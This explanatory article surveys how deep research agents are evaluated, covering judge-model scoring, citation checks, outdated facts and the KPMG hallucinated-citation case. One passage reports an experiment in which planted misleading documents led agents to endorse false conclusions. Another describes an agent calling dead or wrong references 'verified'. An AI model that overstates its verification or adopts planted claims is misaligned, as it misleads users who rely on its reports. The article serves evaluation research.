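# Evaluating deep research agents: how errors of fact and date get past report scores, and how evaluators with search tools try to catch them

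## What deep research agents produce and what there is to judge

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes an open question, plans searches, reads sources on the web and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI and Google both offer one, and several open-source versions exist. Researchers have built benchmarks to compare agents, which are sets of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. A long report is harder to score than an exam answer, and a report with false, outdated or badly argued claims can still score well on many of these benchmarks.

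A report from the consulting firm KPMG gives an idea of what such errors look like in print. *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, published in October 2025, is about how companies around the world serve their customers. ("Agentic" AI carries out multi-step tasks on its own.) In June 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references, tried to trace all 45 citations in the report. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five pointed accurately to a real source, 28 had a paraphrased title or some invented part, and 12 were too vague for anyone to tell which source KPMG meant.

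The investigators also compared the 33 traceable sources with the passages that cited them, though they did not try to verify every claim. They judged that 12 sources supported the passage, seven supported part of it and 14 did not. The accurate citations did no better than the rest. Only one of the five led to a source that fully supported the text, while six of the citations that GPTZero classed as hallucinations (content that a model makes up) led to a supporting source once someone had worked out which page it was.

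Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, republished from the Financial Times, quotes organisations disputing what the report said about their AI agents. The bank UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways called those about it "not accurate". KPMG had also written that the health service in Greater Manchester used AI agents to triage patients and predict readmissions, but the footnote led to a press release about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer.

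Nobody has established how KPMG's staff produced the report. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI and that nobody checked the output. The Financial Times wrote only that the case studies "appear" to come from AI hallucinations. In a statement printed in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, KPMG announced a review and the removal of the report, but neither confirmed nor denied that AI wrote any of it. The case therefore can't be used to estimate any particular agent's error rate. It does show that a polished report with footnotes can circulate for months, since trade publications and a Czech newspaper had already repeated its claims. In July, Constantin (2026) described fake footnotes in PwC reports in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, and in November, Cawley (2026) covered a similar accusation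 in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*.

### From question to report

Suppose an official asks an agent how far Norvale, an invented city, has got in replacing its diesel buses, and what the city should do next. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user states the outcome they need, can choose which websites or files the agent should use, and can change the agent's proposed plan before the work begins.

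The plan splits the question into smaller ones. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, describes several ways to do this. The agent can look up the size of the fleet and the price of chargers in parallel, since neither depends on the other. Other questions must be answered in order. For example, the agent must know which depot the city wants to convert before it can check whether the local grid could supply it. A plan can also branch, so that the agent explores several paths and drops the poor ones.

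Then comes a loop. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce it to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list in which each entry has a title, a web address and a short snippet. A fetch returns the text of one page. The agent reads, looks for gaps in what it has, and searches again, a cycle that Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* describes in much the same terms. The pages it has read pile up in an evidence pool. When the agent stops searching, a language model writes the report, a step that Yu and colleagues express as

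r = f_θ(q, D)

where r is the report, q the question, D the evidence pool and θ the model's learned parameters.

Some systems divide this work among several models. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), an orchestrator plans the tasks, readers extract information from the documents, an aggregator combines their findings into a mini-report for each task, and a writer turns the results into the final text. Each handover is another point where a qualification or a date can get lost.

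The θ in the formula matters for evaluation because the report depends on what the model absorbed in training as well as on the evidence pool. Where the pool has a gap, the model can fill it from memory, and the resulting sentence will look like those around it. Yu and colleagues call this synthesis hallucination. They describe two other typical failures. An agent may find contradictory sources and go with the first or most prominent one without checking. Or it may drift from the user's question over a long run. Synthesis hallucinations and unchecked contradictions are hard to spot from the finished report alone, because the prose gives no sign of them.

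### Why there is no answer key

If the official had asked only for the number of electric buses in Norvale, an evaluator could compare the reply with the right number. Yu and colleagues use the term "deep search" for agents that look for specific facts like this one. The question of what Norvale should do next has no single right answer. One good report might concentrate on the grid and another on the price of batteries, and both could serve the official well. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, ACL 2026) starts from the premise that two experts given the same query will produce different reports that may be equally good.

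Even a single agent does not repeat itself. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent an identical cybersecurity prompt to Google's agent ten times. The median report had 5,292 words, 162 distinct named entities (organisations, products, hacker groups and the like) and 79 distinct web addresses. For each pair of reports they calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items the two have in common divided by the number of items in either:

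J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The median was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for citations. For two reports of median size, that is about 35 shared names out of roughly 290, and one or two shared web addresses.

Part of the variation comes from the search engine. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training such agents, reports that the same search query returned noticeably different results within a short interval, and that the differences were larger after a week. Pykälä and Kaski could not separate this effect from randomness in the writing. An evaluator who scored one of their runs by its overlap with another would count nearly everything in the scored report as an error. But their figures do not show that ten equally good reports exist, because they studied one system and one prompt, they did not check the reports' quality, and two different web pages may well support the same claim.

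Evaluators also score reports in other ways. Some split a report into claims, which are single, checkable statements, and examine the citation attached to each one. Others write a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry different weights. A rubric for the Norvale question might include "gives the size of the electric fleet" and "compares the cost of at least two options". A third approach compares new reports with an existing one, called a reference report. Scoring without a reference report is called reference-free evaluation.

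People can do all of this by hand, but it takes a lot of time. Ben Avraham and colleagues report that the benchmark ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of expert work, or about 28 hours for each of its 101 queries. Most benchmarks therefore leave at least the scoring to a judge model, a language model instructed to score or compare reports. If the criterion "gives the size of the electric fleet" carries 30% of the weight but doesn't include the right number, a judge model can award the full 30% to a report that gives the wrong number.

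### The four things that evaluators score

Benchmarks use different names for what they measure. To organize them, Ben Avraham and colleagues had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 go through the documentation, scoring prompts, rubrics and source code of four benchmarks: DeepResearchGym, DeepResearch Bench, ResearchRubrics and LiveResearchBench. The agents extracted 48 separate criteria, each with a short description. The same model then grouped the criteria by meaning, and every group had to draw on more than one benchmark. This produced four broad headings.

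Presentation quality is how clearly the report is written and organised, including its headings, whatever the content. Task compliance is whether the report does what the user asked. For Norvale, that includes the next steps the official explicitly requested and things the official would expect without asking, such as costs. Analytical depth is whether the recommendation follows from the evidence and whether the report weighs the evidence against it. Source quality is how good the evidence behind the claims is.

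As a check, the researchers used a separate model to convert the criteria into numerical vectors and plotted them. Criteria under the same heading tended to sit near each other, which the researchers offer as qualitative support for the scheme. The scheme describes current practice reasonably well, but the method could not form a group for a concern that only one benchmark scored, or detect one that all four ignored. For instance, no heading covers whether a report is up to date. DREAM, the evaluation system the paper proposes, checks this mainly under task compliance, using a checklist of facts that a current report should contain.

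Ben Avraham and colleagues use the heading "source quality" for two different things: whether a source supports the claim attached to it, and whether the claim is true.

### Cited, supported, true and current

The report for the Norvale official, dated December 2026, might contain the sentence "Norvale runs 120 electric buses." An evaluator can ask whether the sentence has a citation, whether the cited page supports it, whether it was true when the source was published, and whether it is true at the date of the report. Many combinations of answers are possible.

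| What a checker finds | Cited | Supported | True at the source's date | True in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link, but the bus agency does run 120 | No | No | No source to date | Yes |
| The link leads to a current page about a charging depot, with no count of buses; the agency does run 120 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The link leads to a magazine article that gives 120, but its author counted buses on order; the agency has only ever run 80 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
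| The link leads to the agency's fleet list of January 2025, which correctly gives 120; the fleet has since grown to 210 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Evaluators have names for four properties of a report's claims. Claim attribution is the share of checkable claims that have a citation. Citation faithfulness is how well the cited sources support those claims. Factual correctness is whether a claim is true, whether or not the cited source supports it. Temporal validity is whether the claim still holds on the date the report is meant for.

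The KPMG report contains citations that do not support its claims. For example, it says the railway company JR East used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions, but the closest match GPTZero could find for the footnote was a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. An evaluator who only counted footnotes would not have marked the passage down for this.

Faithful citation of a false source is harder to catch, because the link works and the page contains what the report attributes to it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a model write documents that argued for it, by default in the style of a research paper from a prestigious institution. They then added one of these documents to the material that the agents could retrieve. An average of 54.7% of the reports endorsed the false conclusion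 as their own, compared with none when no such document was added.

That figure is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong on the ordinary web, where few pages are written to mislead on the exact question being researched. The experiment is useful here because Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools had each classified as misleading when asked to verify them. Three of those models also powered the open-source agents in the test. So a model may still base a report on a document that it can identify as misleading when asked to check it.

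Reports can also repeat claims that were once true but are now out of date. KPMG's user numbers for the French health company Doctolib seem to date from 2022, according to GPTZero, and Doctolib now gives higher ones. Ben Avraham and colleagues give the example of TikTok's legal status in the United States. In mid-December 2025 its owner, ByteDance, signed a deal for an American joint venture, so a report based on sources from January 2025 would miss the main fact, however carefully it cited them.

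"Norvale runs 120 electric buses" is false in December 2026, but outdated claims are worth separating from other false claims because they need a different check. A checker who searches for other sources on the magazine's false number has a fair chance of finding the agency's own list. A search on the outdated number may turn up a dozen pages from early 2025 that all confirm it, and the checker will wrongly accept it unless they look at the dates.

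Some properties also take more work to check than others. An evaluator can tell from the report alone whether the sentence has a link, but has to open the page to judge whether it supports the sentence. Judging whether the sentence is true requires other sources, and a date if the fact can change. A judge model without search tools has only the text it is given and what it learned in training, which may be older than the report. Ben Avraham and colleagues call this a capability mismatch, because the evaluator lacks the abilities needed to check what it scores.

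## How a judge without tools scores a report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 100 research tasks from 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. A judge model then scored the reports with a method called RACE, which is still in use. The judge has no search tools and works from the task, the report, a list of criteria and a second report for comparison.

### RACE, step by step

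Before scoring starts, a language model removes the report's citations, footnotes and reference list. According to Du and colleagues, long or complicated citations can disturb the judge's scoring. The judge therefore cannot tell which claims had a source.

The first step is to decide what matters for the task. RACE has four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. The judge reads the task and divides a total weight of 1 among them. It does this several times, and RACE takes the average:

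W_d = (1/T) Σ_j w_d^(j)

Here W_d is the final weight of dimension d, T is the number of trials and w_d^(j) is the weight from trial j. The judge's instructions include a sample task, a study of whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars. The weights for this task are 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability.

Next, the judge writes criteria for each dimension, again with weights that add up to 1. For another sample task, on how remote work affects commercial property, one criterion is whether the article covers offices, shops and industrial buildings, with data on vacancy rates. The criterion does not give the rates themselves.

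The judge then receives the new report and a reference report on the same task. For each criterion, it writes a short comparison and gives both reports a mark from 0 to 10. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that marked reports one at a time tended to give them all high marks. The reference reports came from the April 2025 version of Google's deep research agent.

Finally, RACE combines the marks. If s_{d,k}(R) is report R's mark on criterion k of dimension d, and w_{d,k} is the weight of that criterion, then

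S_d(R) = Σ_k w_{d,k} · s_{d,k}(R)

S_int(R) = Σ_d W_d · S_d(R)

S_final = S_int(target) / (S_int(target) + S_int(reference))

The target is the new report. The final score lies between 0 and 1, and published tables multiply it by 100.

### What a score of 50 means

Suppose the judge uses the sample weights above for a report on Norvale's buses and arrives at these marks:

| Dimension | Weight | New report | Reference report |
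|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 8 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 7 | 8 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 9 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 7 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 7.85 | 7.85 |

The new report scores 7.85 / (7.85 + 7.85) = 0.50, or 50 on the published scale. The judge gave it the same total as the reference, though the two reports have different strengths. Two poor reports with totals of 4 would also produce a 50, so the score doesn't measure absolute quality. The scale is also compressed. A new report with a perfect 10 on every criterion would get only 56 against this reference, and one with half the reference's total would get 33.

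Google's agent scored 48.88 in the original tests, close to the 50 expected when a product is compared with its own earlier reports. OpenAI's scored 46.98. By September 2026, *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, reported scores between 50.21 and 55.25 for four systems. A newer judge, GPT-5.5, gave these scores, so they can't be compared directly with those from 2025. The reference reports were still those of April 2025.

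Old references are a problem for questions whose answers change. A reference from April 2025 might correctly list 120 electric buses in Norvale, while a report from December 2026 correctly lists 210. The judge would have two numbers and nothing to show which is current. Ben Avraham and colleagues found in experiments that RACE scores changed little when reports were out of date or contained deliberately flawed arguments.

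Du and colleagues compared RACE's scores with those of three experts, who scored reports from four agents on each of 50 Chinese tasks. RACE ranked pairs of reports on the same task in the same order as the experts 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time. RACE's agreement with the experts fell to 66.6% without the reference report and to 68.3% with one fixed set of criteria for every task. Without any weights it was 71.1%, so the weighting made almost no difference on this measure.

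The experts spent about an hour and a half on each set of four reports, or about 22 minutes per report. Du and colleagues say a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes. At that speed, the experts can't have checked many facts, so their agreement with RACE is weak evidence that it rewards true claims.

### Other ways to get criteria

In RACE, the judge model writes its own criteria. *DeepResearch Arena* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which draws its tasks from recordings of more than 200 academic seminars, also has a model write the criteria but does not use a reference report. In its method, ACE, a model writes a weighted checklist for the task, and a judge scores the report on each item and takes the weighted average.

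Wan and colleagues say ACE reduces bias by using separate models to write and apply the checklist, but in their experiments Gemini 2.5 Flash did both. The same model, with search added, was also one of the eight systems tested, and it came second on the English tasks and third on the Chinese ones. Its reports may have deserved those rankings, but the experiment can't rule out that the judge favoured reports like its own.

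People can review a model-written checklist before it is used. For the 100 queries in Wang, Ming and colleagues' *LiveResearchBench* (2025), GPT-5 wrote the checklists, and several groups of experts checked and corrected them. Building the benchmark took more than 1,500 hours of human work. For a query about the size of the American market for business AI services, one checklist item is "Does the report provide the market size for 2024 and 2025?" Reviewers can confirm that a good report should include these figures, but the item doesn't give the correct ones.

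People wrote all 2,593 criteria for the 101 prompts in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For each prompt, one person drafted the criteria, a second reviewed them and a third made the final changes. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning that they have a strong background in science or engineering and are skilled at designing tasks. They worked on subjects they knew but did not necessarily specialize in.

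Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for mistakes. The judge gives a mark m of 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it does not. The score is

S = Σ_i w_i m_i / Σ_{i: w_i > 0} w_i

so the points go on top and the sum of the positive weights below. A rubric for Norvale might work like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
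|---|---|---|---|
| States that Norvale runs 210 electric buses | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Compares the cost of at least two options | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Discusses whether the grid can supply the depots | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Counts buses on order as buses in service | −4 | 1 | −4 |

The report's points add up to 0 out of a possible 10. If it had not counted the buses on order, it would have scored 4 out of 10, or 40%. In the original tests, no agent reached 68%. In September 2026, Meituan's own system had the best result in the company's comparison, at 79.83%.

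Sharma and colleagues also tried having a model expand the human-written criteria with extra detail. This made the judges much less reliable. Their agreement with people, measured by an F1 score where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.76 to 0.56 for reports by Google's agent. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement from 0.73 to 0.76. Sharma and colleagues conclude that automated expansion cannot replace expert work. The experiment supports this for rewriting criteria people have already written, but it did not test criteria that a model writes from scratch.

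A rubric from one person or source also reflects a particular view of what belongs in a report. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in finance. They sorted 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers. Models then extracted the questions that analysts repeatedly addressed within each type and broke them down into 8,160 yes-or-no checks. For an oil producer, one requirement is a comparison with named competitors, and a report that compares the company only with the industry average gets no credit for it.

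The median expert report covered 54% of the questions for its type. When the researchers scored agents on just the questions that one expert report supported, the agents' scores rose by 10.5 points. The agents' ranking also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.60 with the ranking from the full set, where 1 would mean an identical order. A benchmark that takes its criteria from a single expert report could therefore rank agents differently depending on which report its designers picked.

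RubricAtlas's judges have no web access, and its main score excludes correctness by design. A report that compares an oil producer with three named competitors could get full marks for completeness even if all its production figures were invented. Wang and colleagues assess the validity of arguments separately, but their two judge models showed only limited agreement on it.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from Wikipedia. It starts with an article and follows links up to three steps out to build a tree of related topics. From an article on electric buses, one branch might lead to batteries, then to a type of battery, then to its fire risk. Each link in the tree becomes a criterion, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two linked topics. The benchmark has 44,102 criteria for 144 queries, or about 306 per query, compared with about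 26 in ResearchRubrics.

The tree makes it possible to tell a broad report from a deep one. Breadth B is high when a report covers many of the main branches, and depth D is high when it follows chains of related topics a long way. The overall score is their geometric mean:

S = √(B · D)

A report with 20% breadth and 80% depth gets 40%, lower than the ordinary average of 50%, so strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in the other. The best of 16 agents, running on Claude Opus 5, reached 57.04%.

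What Wikipedia covers differs somewhat from what a reader needs. The model Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53% when it used its own web search, but 47.94% in a set-up that could search only a saved copy of Wikipedia. The two set-ups also organised the research differently, so the source of the information may not explain the whole gap, but the result is what one would expect if staying close to Wikipedia raises scores.

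### The capability mismatch argument

Suppose a judge has to assess the claim that Norvale runs 210 electric buses. It can check the number only if the number appears in the task, the criteria or a reference report, or if the model learned it in training. Otherwise, careful reading will not help. RACE's instructions still require a score for every criterion, so the score will depend on how relevant, detailed and plausible the passage looks.

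Ben Avraham and colleagues' central argument is that agents can look things up and compare sources, while most of the judges that score them cannot. The argument applies most directly to RACE and ACE, where a model without tools both writes the criteria and applies them, but they find the mismatch in every type of benchmark they examined. They call the result the "Mirage of Synthesis", in which a report reads well and matches its sources, and this hides errors of fact, date and reasoning.

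The gap between a judge's training data and current events grows as a benchmark ages. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge for RACE in June 2025. In September 2026 Meituan used it to score reports on ResearchRubrics, and in October Huang and colleagues used it for DRBench Pro. By then its training data was missing more than a year of events. A judge might also mark down a report for correctly mentioning an event that happened after its training ended, such as the TikTok deal of December 2025.

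ResearchRubrics has a category for the use of references, including whether they support the claims, but its judge receives only the prompt, the report and the criterion. The judge can assess whether a reference looks relevant, but it can't open the source to check. LiveResearchBench gives web access to the judge that checks citations, while its other judges work from the text alone.

### What such a judge can still catch

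Some errors are visible in the report itself. If the introduction lists 120 electric buses in Norvale and a table lists 210, a judge can notice the conflict without knowing which number is right. In LiveResearchBench, two judge models look for as many contradictions as they can, and the score starts at 100 and drops with each one. Their assessments agreed with human assessments 82% of the time.

How the task is set makes a large difference. When Wang and colleagues asked the same kinds of models to rate a report with a single score from 0 to 10, agreement with people was below 60%. The models tended to judge a report good overall and then miss errors in the details. They did better when they searched for one kind of problem at a time.

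A consistency check won't catch an error that a report repeats throughout, such as the same wrong number of buses on every page. Good coverage doesn't guarantee consistency, either. In LiveResearchBench, Grok-4 Heavy had the highest coverage score, 89.3, but one of the lowest consistency scores, 59.4.

A judge without tools can also detect omissions, as long as the criteria name what the report should contain. When the RubricAtlas researchers deleted parts of reports, scores fell on the questions those parts had answered. Padding the reports with extra text did not detectably raise scores. The padding result matters because longer reports often score higher. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for the agents from Google and OpenAI, but could not tell how much of this came from useful content and how much from a bias towards long reports.

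A judge can also recognise some falsehoods from memory. If a report described Switzerland as a member of the European Union, a current model could probably spot the mistake, but it is less certain that it would do so while scoring a long report. The fixed part of RACE's scoring instructions does not mention looking for false statements, and a criterion such as "covers the main trading partners" would not direct the judge to the error. A model is also less likely to have learned obscure facts, such as the size of a city's bus fleet, than famous ones.

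### When the criteria contain the answer

The argument is weakest when the rubric writer has already looked up the fact. In the ResearchRubrics example above, the criterion "states that Norvale runs 210 electric buses" includes the number, so a judge without tools can compare it with the report and mark the report down for saying 120.

DeepResearch Bench II, a separate benchmark with 132 tasks, works largely in this way. Its 9,430 criteria come from articles by experts, and a report passes a criterion only if it contains the required fact or conclusion. If the criterion includes a number, the report has to match it. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives scores of 81 to 87% for the presentation of the same four systems' reports, but only 42 to 46% for recall of information, even though all four systems scored above the reference reports on RACE. A low recall score mainly shows that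 a report leaves facts out, which doesn't necessarily mean that it says anything false.

Facts in a rubric can also go out of date. If Norvale buys 30 more buses, the criterion will penalise reports that give the new total. One solution is to set a cutoff date in the question. A task in DeepResearch Bench II, for instance, covers methods of managing investments up to April 2024, so later developments can't change what belongs in the answer. For questions about the present, someone has to keep the rubric current, which adds to the work of creating it, already about 28 hours per query for ResearchRubrics.

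DREAM, a system by Ben Avraham and colleagues, uses an agent to search the web for the facts on its checklist. A judge without tools then compares the report with the checklist. In this design, the evaluator needs search tools to gather the facts, but not always to score the report.

However, a rubric with 26 criteria will miss most of the individual claims in a 5,000-word report. Whoever writes the rubric can anticipate common mistakes, such as counting buses on order, but not every number or event that an agent might invent. The capability mismatch remains for those claims.

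Du and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that agents that write better reports also make fewer mistakes, which a benchmark would have to assume if it left these claims unchecked. Of the four deep research agents they tested, Google's and OpenAI's had the highest RACE scores but the lowest shares of citations that supported the attached claims, at 81.4% and 78.0%. Perplexity's agent had the highest share, 90.2%, and came third on RACE. Four agents are too few to establish a pattern, and a supported claim can still be false.

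## What citation checks measure and what they miss

Du and colleagues calculated the shares of supported citations they reported with a method called FACT, which accompanies RACE in *DeepResearch Bench*. RACE removes a report's citations before scoring. FACT opens the cited web pages and checks whether they support the sentences that cite them. FACT therefore uses evidence from outside the report, but only evidence that the agent selected.

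### How FACT checks a citation

Suppose the Norvale report says "Norvale runs 210 electric buses and will convert its northern depot next", with a link to the bus agency's fleet list. A judge model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original tests) first splits the text into statements and pairs each one with its cited URL. The Norvale sentence gives two pairs, one about the buses and one about the depot. If the report repeats the number of buses later with the same link, the judge keeps only one copy, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a well-supported fact.

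A tool called Jina Reader then fetches the text of each page, and the judge decides whether the text supports the statement. If the fleet list gives 210 buses but doesn't mention the depot, the first pair passes and the second fails. FACT has no label for partial support.

Du and colleagues report each system's citation accuracy, which is the share of pairs that pass, and its "effective citations", which is the average number of passing pairs per task. Google's agent averaged 111.21 effective citations, OpenAI's 40.79 and Perplexity's 31.26.

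Accuracy alone can mislead, because an agent can score well by citing very little. Of the 16 systems in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest accuracy (94.04%), but it averaged fewer than ten effective citations per task and had the lowest RACE score.

The judge also has to check what the number on the page refers to. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a related check, which compares the numbers in papers written by AI agents with the agents' own result files. In one paper, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the files. The best match was a configuration setting, not a result, and human annotators concluded that the claim had the wrong source. Similarly, a web page could contain the number 210 because Norvale has 210 chargers.

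### Claims without a citation

FACT checks pairs of statements and URLs, so it ignores any statement without a link. A report with 100 checkable claims could cite sources for five of them, get all five right and score 100% for accuracy. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), who built DEER, a benchmark for expert-level reports, argue that evaluators need to verify claims across the whole report.

DREAM includes uncited claims in its citation score. A model lists the report's factual and argumentative claims, leaving out common knowledge, subjective comments and announcements of what the next section will cover. Claim attribution is then

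CA = cited claims / all verifiable claims

Next, the system fetches the page behind each cited claim. A judge model gives the claim one of five labels: supported, partially supported, neutral, contradicted or unverifiable. Citation faithfulness for a report is

CF = (N_supp + 0.5 N_part) / (N_supp + N_part + N_neu + N_con)

where each N is the number of claims with that label. Ben Avraham and colleagues average CA and CF over all reports and combine them into a score that they call citation integrity:

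CI = 2 · CA · CF / (CA + CF)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of two numbers. Suppose an agent cites sources for 80% of its claims, but the sources support only 10% of the cited claims. The ordinary average of 0.80 and 0.10 is 0.45, which is too high for an agent whose citations mostly fail. The harmonic mean is (2 × 0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 + 0.10), or about 0.18.

Even a score of 0.18 overstates how well the claims are supported, since only about 8% of them (0.80 × 0.10) have a citation that supports them. An agent that cites sources for 10% of its claims and gets 80% of those citations right would also score 0.18. Its readers would have to check most claims without a citation, while the first agent's readers would find that most of the cited pages don't support the text.

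### Pages that won't open

A fetch can fail because the agent invented the address, the page has since disappeared, a paywall blocks access, or the page loads its text in a way the tool can't handle. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a report with 24 references. Several had dead links, and others led to reviews instead of original research. The system that wrote the report still described every source as verified.

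Pages can also change after an agent reads them. If Norvale's agency updates its fleet list from 120 buses to 210 at the same URL, a citation that matched the page when the agent wrote the report will fail a later check. The longer an evaluator waits, the more pages will have changed and the more links will have stopped working.

An evaluator needs a rule for counting citations it can't check. DREAM leaves unverifiable claims out of the denominator for faithfulness but still counts them as cited claims in the attribution score. A dead link can therefore raise attribution without lowering faithfulness.

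*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a proposal for making the evidence behind AI output visible, mainly measures the share of all evaluated claims that have full support. It also reports assessment coverage, the share of claims whose evidence the evaluator could open and assess.

Two invented reports with 100 verifiable claims each illustrate the difference. They differ only in 20 links, which in report A lead to pages that don't support the claims and in report B are dead. The table assumes that DREAM's judge labels every claim with a dead link unverifiable.

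| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 12 | 12 |
| Cited but not supported | 28 | 8 |
| Cited but impossible to check | 40 | 60 |
| Not cited | 20 | 20 |
| Claim attribution | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Citation faithfulness | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Citation integrity | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Share of all claims with full support | 12% | 12% |
| Assessment coverage | 40% | 20% |

Report B gets a much higher citation integrity score, though it gives the reader no more usable evidence. The measure with all claims in the denominator stays at 12%, but it counts a good journal article behind a paywall the same way as an invented web address. The coverage figure at least shows how much of the result depends on pages that nobody could check.

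### DREAM's results for three open agents

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested three open-source agents on 231 queries from DeepResearch Bench, LiveResearchBench and ResearchRubrics. The agents were LangChain Open Deep Research running on GPT-5, Smolagents Open Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, and Tongyi Deep Research.

| Agent | Claim attribution | Citation faithfulness | Citation integrity, all queries |
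|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | about 75–80% | about 10–20% | 15.92 |
| Smolagents | about 5–15% | about 35–55% | 4.78 |
| Tongyi | about 5–15% where it cited at all | about 35–55% where it cited at all | 1.03 |

LangChain's agent cited sources for most of its claims, but the sources seldom supported them. The other two agents rarely cited anything, and Tongyi's cited nothing on two of the three benchmarks.

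The published scores don't quite fit the formula. An attribution of 75% and a faithfulness of 10% would give a citation integrity of 17.6, but LangChain scored 14.43 on DeepResearch Bench and 11.90 on LiveResearchBench. The researchers may have scored each report and then averaged the scores, which generally gives a lower result than applying the formula to the average attribution and faithfulness.

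The judge labelled a high proportion of LangChain's and Smolagents' citations unverifiable, though Ben Avraham and colleagues give no percentage. They take the label to mean that the sources often could not corroborate the claims. If so, the faithfulness figures are too high, because the formula leaves out unverifiable citations.

A report can have a low citation score and still be correct. In DREAM's separate check of factual correctness, Smolagents had the highest overall score, 58.15. LangChain, which scored highest on citation integrity, had the lowest factual score, 44.64.

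### An audit of public systems

Commercial products have citation problems too. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) audited public search and deep research systems as they stood on August 27, 2025. Of its 303 questions, 168 were on debated issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Scripts entered the questions on the products' ordinary websites and collected the answers, citations and source lists.

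FACT compares a statement only with the page it cites. DeepTRACE compares it with every source that the system lists. The result is two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid, C, records which sources the statement cites, and the other, F, records which sources support it. This table combines the two for part of a Norvale report:

| Statement | Fleet list | Grid study | Magazine article |
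|---|---|---|---|
| Norvale runs 210 electric buses | Supports | | Cited |
| The northern depot needs a new substation | | Cited and supports | |
| New chargers will cost €9 million | | Cited | |

With 1 for yes and 0 for no in each cell, two of the measures are

citation accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × F) / ΣF

where the multiplication is cell by cell. The example has three citations, one of which is accurate, so its accuracy is 1/3. The sources support statements in two places, and the report cites one of them, so its thoroughness is 1/2.

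FACT would fail both the first and third statements. DeepTRACE shows that another listed source supports the first, which needs only a different link. No listed source supports the third, so DeepTRACE calls it an unsupported statement.

Two other measures are the share of listed sources that the text never cites and the share needed to support every claim that at least one source supports. The remaining three check whether the answer is relevant, whether it covers only one side of a debate, and whether it is both one-sided and highly confident.

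The results for deep research systems varied widely:

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| You.com ARI | 62.9% | 39.3% | 96.8% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

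You.com's ARI listed about 199 sources per answer. It had the highest thoroughness and the lowest accuracy in the table because it cited nearly every source that supported a statement, along with many that didn't.

A report can also cite its sources accurately and still be one-sided. For example, a report that lists only the benefits of electric buses could pass every citation check. GPT-5 deep research had the best-supported statements, but it covered only one side in 54.7% of its answers to debate questions.

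There are reasons to be cautious about these percentages. The fetching tool failed on about 15% of addresses, and the researchers excluded those sources from the checks that needed their text. On a sample of 100 support decisions, the judge model's answers correlated with people's at 0.62, which the researchers call moderate agreement. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text.

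For three of the seven configurations in the published table, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, though the definitions don't require this. GPT-5 deep research also has the same figure, 87.5%, for relevance, source necessity and citation thoroughness. These matches could be coincidences, or they could be signs of an error in the calculations.

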